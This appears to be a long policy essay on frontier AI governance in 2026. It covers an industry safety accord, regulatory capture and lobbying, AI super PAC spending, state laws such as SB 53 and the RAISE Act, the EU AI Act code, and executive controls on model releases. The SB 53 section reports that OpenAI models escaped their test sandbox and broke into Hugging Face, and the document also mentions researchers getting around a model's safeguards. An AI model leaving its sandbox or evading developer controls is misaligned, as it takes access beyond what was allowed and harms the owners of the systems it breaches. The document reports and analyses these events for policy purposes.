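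This may explain who signed. Huang, who had opposed slowing down, signed for Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had endorsed Amodei's essay within hours, according to Parekh, but Microsoft did not sign. Neither did Amazon or any developer based outside the United States. A signature is therefore weak evidence of whether a company is willing to slow down.

Under the accord, each company would choose an outside auditor or evaluator to "partner with", and would presumably pay for the work. Desai points out that the text doesn't specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, or agree to an audit too narrow to cover the main risks. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

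The auditor's findings go to the board committee. According to the text, the four layers will give the public confidence, but none of them requires a company to publish anything. An outsider may never learn what an auditor found, or whether the company disagreed.

If the auditor finds a fault, the company has to fix it, and the board committee has to make sure it does. The accord doesn't require the company to stop training or hold back a release in the meantime. Although the accord relies on outside auditors, Duball quotes Trump as saying of it that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex.

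The dates agreed in December make the accord more concrete. Stan reports that by December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to convene the board committee. An outsider could check some of this, such as whether a company has announced a roadmap. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so all six could meet the January deadline with different ones.

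Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators, but the resemblance is limited. An auditor who visited once a year would satisfy the accord's text, whereas an embedded evaluator would be present while the company decided what to train and how.

### Has anything slowed?

Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, and paused general releases. It had planned to begin pretraining in November, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that it will now wait until at least January. The pause in releases is to last until the company has improved the classifiers that detect misuse. According to Parekh, Amodei said that no incident had caused the training delay and that the company might extend it.

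Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from teams that make models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards. Over 100 more were now moving, including several of its most senior capability researchers. If these transfers last, they may slow the company for longer than the delay does. However, Anthropic calls its voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes Amodei's view that "a six-week delay is very substantial". He notes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks could use up much of a lead. But six weeks is short compared with the year or two that he thought safety research could use.

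There is less evidence that companies are slowing down together. OpenAI slowed Astra a month before the essay, and it pulled a release in September because of security worries. According to Lotz, on November 30 it echoed Amodei's call for guardrails, which is much easier than matching his delay. Neither the accord nor Anthropic's list of voluntary steps caps spending or computing power, which would be the clearest measures of whether the whole industry was holding back. Anthropic can also use the chips it would have needed for pretraining to improve its existing models.

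*Coordinated Pausing*, an older proposal, describes four ways developers could pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. They could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree collectively to pause under certain conditions, share a single auditor and all pause if any model fails, or be required to pause by law. Anthropic's delay is closest to voluntary pausing, though no failed test triggered it. The accord provides for auditors but not for a common test or a pause. Amodei's principles would amount to a legal requirement. Nobody has publicly adopted the collective agreement or the shared auditor, the two arrangements in which rivals bind one another, and antitrust law makes these two the most difficult.

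### Who gains from a slower race?

Anthropic, the company that called most loudly for a slowdown, was also ahead of its rivals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A leader has an obvious interest in a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. Amodei's own essay gives this some support, since it recommends coordinated pacing partly because developers could do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

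Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. The objection has some merit, because a company that publishes its model's weights would struggle to meet a rule that requires more security as capabilities grow.

However, Altman and Musk also endorsed the slowdown, and a freeze that helped only Anthropic would have hurt them. They may have had other motives, since slowing the leader helps whoever is behind, and Musk rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic. The November outline also doesn't amount to a freeze. Its rules would apply only near the frontier, and the waiting period would affect whoever had just trained the best model, so companies further back could catch up. Anthropic's own delay has the same effect. These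 facts weaken the charge of self-interest, but they don't settle Karpf's main question of whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, because a company that sets its own waiting period can also end it.

Companies that sell shares on expectations of rapid growth will find it harder to slow down later. In September, ABC News described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards potentially record-breaking offerings. OpenAI then postponed its offering. Altman said that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went ahead with its offering, and its shares rose on the day it announced the six-week delay. Investors may have seen caution as protection against lawsuits, which Anthropic's prospectus had warned about. They may also have thought that such a short delay wouldn't matter much. Neither explanation suggests that they would tolerate a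 year-long pause.

Häggström thinks the whole approach is wrong, because a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop whatever its rivals do. He objects that Amodei won't adopt even the 60-to-90-day wait alone. In a recent debate about whether OpenAI and Anthropic should "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", Mowshowitz also supported stopping, while the writer Scott Alexander opposed it. Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't test that promise, and Anthropic has already withdrawn a more specific promise to pause.

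Defenders of the accord argue more modestly that a start is better than nothing. The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and the December dates show that the companies and the government kept working on it after the signing. But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Two weeks of public demands for a slower race ended in an agreement about audits. If legislators treat the accord as a reason to wait, as research on environmental pledges suggests they might, it could delay the only measures that would slow every company at once.

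## Do companies capture the rules, or do governments capture the companies?

People use "regulatory capture" for two opposite complaints about the AI industry. Some critics of Amodei's call for a slowdown thought he wanted strict rules to protect his lead. Others think AI companies mostly want weak rules, or none. The evidence so far supports the second complaint better than the first, though it doesn't quite prove either. Governments can also bend companies to their own purposes, and the American government has done so openly since 2025.

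### Why small groups win

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a small group with a lot at stake often defeats a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million households $5 a year and brings five companies $100 million each. The households lose as much in total as the companies gain. Each company can afford a large team of lobbyists, but hardly any household will campaign over $5, especially if it would benefit just as much from its neighbours' efforts.

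The economist George Stigler drew on Olson's argument to explain who gets the rules they want, according to ProMarket (2021). In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. He thought industries sought four favours from the state: cash, barriers against new competitors, help against substitute products, and price-fixing. Barriers are more attractive than cash, because cash draws new competitors into the industry to share it.

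One of Stigler's examples is the weight limits that American states put on lorries in the early 1930s, when lorries were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds if a lorry served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A rule meant only to protect the roads would not have made that distinction.

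Few cases are as clear as this, and Stigler was willing to infer a rule's purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, object that this makes capture far too easy to find, since almost any regulation moves money from some people to others. They ask for three kinds of evidence:

1. An account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
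2. A shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's.
3. Proof that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this standard will miss some real cases. They also distinguish between strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no rule would, and weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. People who allege capture often want to abolish the rule, but weak capture is only a reason to repair it.

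### Testing a bill and a code

California's SB 1047 is a good test case because companies did much of their lobbying in public. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. Both houses passed it by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

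Carpenter suggests in ProMarket defining the public interest by looking at what Congress and the president have written into law. SB 1047, a state bill, has less authority by that standard because the legislature passed it but the governor vetoed it. Its aim can still serve as a working definition, though opponents disputed it, arguing that the public would lose more from slower innovation than it gained in safety.

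In August, Wiener accepted amendments, some of which Anthropic had requested. The amendments removed a planned state agency for frontier models and largely prevented the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before they caused harm. The governor then vetoed the bill, and California had no law on frontier AI safety until it passed a milder bill a year later.

The companies clearly intended to influence the bill. Anthropic requested changes in a letter, while OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. It is harder to show both that they caused a shift in policy and that the shift harmed the public. Wiener said he had amended the bill in response to Anthropic, so the company clearly influenced the text. But the amendments may have served the public if they helped the bill pass the legislature. The veto did more damage to the bill's aim,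 but its cause is less certain. Newsom said the bill singled out the largest models while ignoring smaller ones used in risky settings, and some academics and Democrats in Congress had also opposed it. The companies' lobbying may have been decisive, but the public record doesn't establish that.

Little evidence supports the claim by some opponents of SB 1047 that the bill was an attempt at capture, designed to protect the leading companies from start-ups. Three of those companies opposed the bill, and its $100 million threshold exempted nearly every start-up.

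In Europe, the public interest is easier to define but the industry's role is harder to establish. A stated aim of the EU's AI Act is to ensure a high level of protection for fundamental rights. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), say that the code of practice under that act weakened over successive drafts until protections for human rights were optional. That is a shift away from the law's stated purpose. Companies took part in the drafting, but this doesn't prove that they caused the change. Comparing their comments with the changes between drafts would provide better evidence.

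### How companies influence policy

Most lobbying is less well documented than the lobbying over SB 1047, so for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who had seen it happen. In 17 interviews in early 2024, they showed experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in American AI policy.

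| Channel | Interviews naming it, out of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer attention towards some problems and solutions and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists and executives meet officials, privately or at events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund researchers or supply the computing power they need |
| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold awkward facts and publicise flattering ones |
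| Status | 7 | Officials defer to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies shape coverage, which then influences officials |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried that the rules would end up too weak, or that there would be none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that the companies were trying to build barriers or would gain much from them.

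The counts show which channels these experts noticed, which may differ from the ones that worked best. The list may have prompted some answers, and Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Only four experts named donations and gifts as an important channel, but the interviews took place before AI companies became big spenders in elections.

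Some of the experts discussed voluntary frameworks as a form of agenda-setting, worrying that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the White House commitments were setting the terms for later regulation. A legislator with little time may well start from a text that companies have already accepted. Wei and colleagues add that this isn't always harmful and that self-regulation can often be beneficial. But a weak promise can do damage even if every company keeps it, because it may become the model for a weak law.

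Birhane and colleagues counted 249 instances of similar tactics in 100 news articles. The argument that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They say their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Many of their instances would not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires both an attempt to change policy and an actual change.

Industry accounted for most of the recorded lobbying on AI in Washington and Brussels in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% that year, and industry hired 85% of them. In Brussels, 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. OpenAI reported $1.76 million of federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. That is a small sum for a company of its size, and far less than AI interests have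 since spent on elections.

### The 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Those focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two rival networks led the spending.

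Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. By April it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

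Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. In February the company announced a $20 million gift to a nonprofit in the network, saying it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" (WYSU, 2026). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using the money on elections (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The restriction may have little effect, because a group that receives money for non-election work can spend more of its other funds on campaigns.

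The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, by Stan's figures. Fortune (2026) puts the total at $27 million, including spending by other groups that supported Bores. Micah Lasher won with 39% of the vote and said he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores without gaining an obvious ally.

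After that the networks became more cautious. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Its largest spending in a close race supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Stan puts the spending on Graham at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost, but the Alabama Republican whose primary campaign it had supported with $960,000 also lost in November. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that Democrats won control of Congress and that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

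The money may have bought influence despite the losses. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn't* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry spreads small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to reward loyalty. Spending on safe seats can serve the same purpose for AI. But White also thinks much of the cryptocurrency groups' power came from legislators' fear of them, and that defeats reduce this fear. If the same is true of AI, Leading the Future is weaker than its bank balance of just over $20 million suggests. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

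State elections may matter more than congressional ones, since several important AI laws have come from the states. Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs for state races, according to The Daily Signal's *The New Kingmakers*. That is nearly as much as all the AI super PACs spent on races for Congress.

The two networks gave voters a choice between rival parts of the same industry. Molly White, an independent researcher who tracks this spending, told WYSU that the networks' fight mirrored the commercial rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. Groups without a company behind them had far less money, roughly as Olson's theory would predict. The Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers support, had nearly $400,000 in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

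### Who understands the technology?

A regulator can also become dependent on an industry without lobbying, if the industry employs most of the people who understand the technology. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson calculated that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs joined industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. The research group Epoch AI estimated that companies' share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025.

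Academics who want to study large models often need a company's help. Birhane and colleagues list dual appointments, sponsored doctorates and joint grants that draw universities closer to companies. An academic with company funding may still be honest, but a company is unlikely to provide computing power for research that would embarrass it.

Legislators have less expertise than academics. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who know how little they understand will turn to the dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

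Carpenter and Moss's standard would miss much of this because it requires intent. If a regulator adopts a company's danger threshold because nobody outside has the means to develop another, the company may have done nothing wrong. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and independent funding for research. Government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation produced the evidence that cast doubt on OpenAI's judgement about GPT-5.3-Codex, but they could test the model before release only because OpenAI provided access.

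Keeping AI companies from influencing a regulator wouldn't be enough to make it neutral. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, teachers, healthcare providers and media companies, and that these groups could try to turn a central regulator against AI.

### How a state steers a company

Stigler also called the state a "potential resource or threat" to every industry. He mentioned that it might use an industry for "alien purposes", but he wrote much more about industries using the state. In AI, governments have at least five ways to steer a company without passing a law about its models.

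Procurement is the mildest way for a government to pressure AI companies. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only what the government buys, but a company that doesn't want to maintain a separate version has a reason to change its model for everyone. The government can also threaten to stop buying, as the Pentagon did when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

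Export controls give the US government power over companies that don't need its contracts. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Export controls are usually meant to protect national security, but the payment did nothing to reduce the security risk of selling the chips to China. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks.

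A state can also buy shares. In August 2025 the US government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting grants into equity. It agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so it doesn't run the company. A similar stake in a frontier AI company would still create a conflict of interest, because the government would lose money if it slowed the company down.

The government can easily withdraw security clearances, and a company can't do classified work without them. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at SentinelOne, a cybersecurity company that employed Chris Krebs. As a federal official, Krebs had said that the 2020 election was secure. He resigned from the company a week after the order.

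Nationalisation would go furthest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Later that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, though it proposed contracts with companies rather than public ownership. A president would probably need Congress's approval for an outright takeover, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills on his own authority. Nationalisation could end the commercial race within a country, but it would make the government the developer of the systems it was supposed to regulate.

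A government can steer a company without capturing it. Most people would want it to make a developer protect its model weights from thieves, for example. Steering becomes capture when officials use public power for their own benefit, and Carpenter and Moss's three kinds of evidence can help identify such cases. The SentinelOne case comes close to meeting their standard. Security clearances exist to protect secrets, but the president used them against the employer of a critic, Krebs, and complained in the order about what Krebs had said.

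Companies and governments can capture each other at the same time. The Trump administration has issued an order against state AI laws, which is roughly what Leading the Future wants. It has also coerced individual companies in the ways described above. A company that depends on licences and contracts has good reason to keep the promises officials care about, but less reason to keep those they find inconvenient, such as limits on how the government may use a model.

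### Safety talk and innovation talk

One theory is that companies talk about safety to get rules that their competitors can't afford to follow. Another is that they talk about innovation to prevent safety laws. Either way, companies would lobby in the name of the public good, so we can't tell from their speeches which theory is right. We would learn more from their behaviour in specific situations.

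| Situation | If safety talk is a way to exclude rivals | If innovation talk is a way to block safety law |
|---|---|---|
| A bill exempts small developers | A large company loses interest in it | A large company opposes it anyway |
| A company lobbies in private | It asks for licences or fixed costs that rivals can't afford | It asks for weaker duties than it supports in public |
| A bill demands more than the company already does | The company wants to return to its current practice | The company opposes the bill and may offer a voluntary pledge instead |
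| Congress proposes one national rule as strict as the toughest state law | The company supports it if the rule burdens rivals more | The company opposes it, despite having complained about differing state laws |

The available evidence mostly suggests that large AI companies resist rules that would bind them. California's SB 1047 exempted small developers, and OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it anyway. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

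One expert doubted the exclusion theory, thinking that AI developers weren't trying to build barriers through regulation because they had yet to commercialise their products successfully. That reason is now out of date, because developers have large revenues to defend. Another expert's reason is more relevant today. When a training run costs a billion dollars, the cost keeps out most rivals without regulation. But a rule could still hurt an established competitor that is slightly behind, or developers that publish their model weights.

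The exclusion theory would fit Anthropic best, since the company leads the field and asks for binding rules. Amodei's November outline is mixed evidence. It would exempt companies far from the frontier, which suggests it isn't meant to exclude start-ups. But parts of it, such as embedded evaluators, would make competitors do what Anthropic already does, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may support regulation for that reason.

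Those who warn about regulatory capture have interests too. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that would rather avoid regulation, and Wei and colleagues list the firm among those whose warnings may be self-serving.

A safety rule that helps a large company may still be worth having. The economist Sam Peltzman, as summarised by Conversable Economist (2022), gives the example of American drug regulation. Large companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective more easily than small ones, but the requirement may still benefit patients. Moss and Carpenter likewise argue that the old picture of established companies buying rules that keep out competitors is increasingly hard to reconcile with how regulation works, particularly since the rise of health, safety and environmental rules.

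The last row of the table may soon provide better evidence. Leading the Future says it wants one national rulebook. If the new Congress proposes one as strict as the toughest state law, the network will have to either support it or give another reason for opposing it.

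## When does a voluntary framework become binding?

California can now fine a frontier AI company for breaking its own safety framework, although the company still writes the framework and can change it. Voluntary commitments can have legal effect in other ways too. Companies can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the European Union's AI law, and American plaintiffs can sue over what a company has told its customers or shareholders. In June 2026 the US government ordered officials to design a framework that it called voluntary, and ten days later it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

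The political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal treat how binding a rule is as a matter of degree. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), they describe hard law as legally obligatory, precise, and backed by someone, such as a court, with authority to interpret and apply it. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. They were writing about agreements between states, but their scheme also explains why a legal duty to keep a vague promise may change very little.

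### State laws that enforce a company's own words

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, took effect in January 2026. The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model helping someone make a weapon or escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

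The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of unreleased model weights. The company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, it normally sends the state a confidential summary of the risks from its internal use of models. It must not make materially false statements about whether it follows its framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

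Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of the year's total. Delaying a flagship model by a week could easily cost more, so the fine alone doesn't make a promise credible. An investigation would add embarrassment and legal costs. The law also protects safety staff who report violations to the attorney general.

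Legislators had originally proposed a maximum of $10 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists other concessions, such as removing contractors from the whistleblower protections and withholding assessments of internally used models from the public. Anthropic supported the bill.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and also requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original figures were $10 million and $30 million.

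New York's law differs from California's mainly in creating an office within the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can write regulations, including extra reporting and publication requirements. Companies must tell it who owns 5% or more of them and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. This gives New York something closer to a regulator than California has, but neither state requires officials to approve a framework before a company relies on it.

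### A standard the company can rewrite

SB 53 requires a company to define danger thresholds but does not specify where they should be. A company that sets them very high, or describes its precautions loosely, can comply by doing little. It can also change its framework at any time if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The justification does not need anyone's approval. A company could therefore withdraw a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

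The law may discourage precise promises, because it penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks. A promise to keep a model's score on a dangerous-capability test below a certain number is much easier to enforce than a promise to take appropriate precautions, because the attorney general can check the score. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. The bans on false statements and the duty to publish risk assessments counteract this, because a company with a vague framework still has to disclose something about each model.

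California does not appear to have brought an enforcement case under SB 53 so far, over GPT-5.3-Codex or any other model. If a court heard a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the company would at least no longer control the interpretation.

The break-in at Hugging Face exposed another gap. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure how well they could hack, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service connecting their test environment to the outside. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, because the duty to report mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and this one did neither.

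One category of incident in the law requires no injury. It covers models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law excludes only tests designed to elicit such deception. KQED says this exclusion covers the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was testing hacking. The attorney general could argue that the escape counted, but would have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and didn't merely exploit faulty software. New York has a shorter deadline, but its definition is nearly the same, so the same question would have arisen there. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but that more work was needed.

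### The European code

The EU began with binding duties and then added a voluntary code on how to meet them. Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the European Commission about those models and to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out detailed measures, can use it to show that they comply with the act. Companies that refuse to sign must show compliance by other means.

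Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Both companies still have to meet the act's duties, so their choice matters less than a refusal to sign the White House accord. Signatories still write their own safety frameworks and decide how much risk is acceptable, but a regulator can challenge the result.

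That regulator is the Commission's AI Office. Until August 2, 2026, it could engage with developers only informally. It can now demand documents and access to models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and fine companies up to 3% of global annual turnover. For the company with $10 billion in revenue, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation. A company can be punished just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

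So far the AI Office seems to have relied on talks with companies. The European Commission called "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and said that, in one important way, "nothing changes in August". Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, expects the office to use its formal powers if the dialogues don't resolve its concerns. No formal case against a frontier developer under the new powers appears to have become public by early December. Private talks may still have changed what companies do, since both sides know formal action could follow, but outsiders can't tell.

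The Commission has been willing to open formal cases about AI under other laws. In January 2026 it began investigating X under the Digital Services Act after manipulated sexual images made with Grok appeared on the platform, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. Evidence of that harm was already online, whereas the AI Office would have to show that a company had misjudged a danger that hadn't yet materialised.

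Binding rules can weaken too. Help Net Security also describes a package of amendments that postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Those rules are separate from the ones for frontier models, but companies can see that other European deadlines may be postponed too.

### Lawsuits and share offerings

Anything a company publishes about safety is also a statement to its customers, and American consumer law penalises deceptive statements. The FTC built much of its online privacy work this way. No general federal law required websites to have privacy policies, but the FTC could act against a company that published one and broke it. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier order about its privacy promises.

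States are starting to use similar laws against AI companies. Florida has asked a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, according to the privacy group EPIC, which emphasises that no law exempts AI. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The coalition has not yet sued. Federal action looks less likely. Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

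Deception law applies even to companies that never joined a voluntary framework, but it has the same weakness as SB 53. It penalises companies whose actions don't match their statements, so a company can avoid penalties by saying less.

Selling shares to the public can also make a company legally accountable for following its voluntary framework. Under American securities law, investors can sue if a prospectus contains a materially false statement or omits a material fact. If a company told investors that it followed its safety policy when it didn't, and its shares fell once the truth came out, the damages could far exceed a $1 million fine. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that autonomous models could increase the potential for harm, Duball reports. Such warnings also protect the company, because an investor who bought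 shares after reading them will find it harder to claim deception. Securities law compensates only shareholders for their losses, and they would have little to sue over if cutting corners raised the share price.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and the law firm Gerstein Harrow filed the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in San Francisco. Their claim rests on a Californian law against unauthorised access to computers, not on a promise. According to Duball, they cite SB 53 in arguing that OpenAI can't escape responsibility by pointing out that its models acted autonomously. They needed another statute for the claim itself because private plaintiffs can't collect SB 53's penalties.

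Plaintiffs will have difficulty proving intent. The Californian computer law applies to people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI's staff didn't tell the models to leave the test environment. But they had told the models to hack and removed the filters that would have stopped them. Duball also cites a New York Times report that the company had ignored employees' security concerns months earlier. Plaintiffs can demand internal records of that kind if the case goes far enough, which may worry a company more than the damages. A published safety framework could also help plaintiffs, since it shows which precautions the company considered reasonable.

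### A voluntary framework that nobody can read

President Trump's June order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, relies on executive power instead of courts. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. Under one clause, none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

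On June 12, Anthropic received a directive under export-control law to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees who were foreign nationals, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut the models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

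The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and the models returned the next day. At the same time, Anthropic promised the government expanded early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing, though it described some of this as continuing existing work.

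OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to the government's request to limit GPT-5.6, and on June 26 it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The administration cleared a broad launch in early July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

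Officials have described their role in model releases inconsistently. After the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In mid-July, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating who would get early access to new models, a choice the companies used to make. A White House official replied that the administration doesn't approve releases, according to the CNBC story, which ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

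The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in mid-October that the public still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had seen it.

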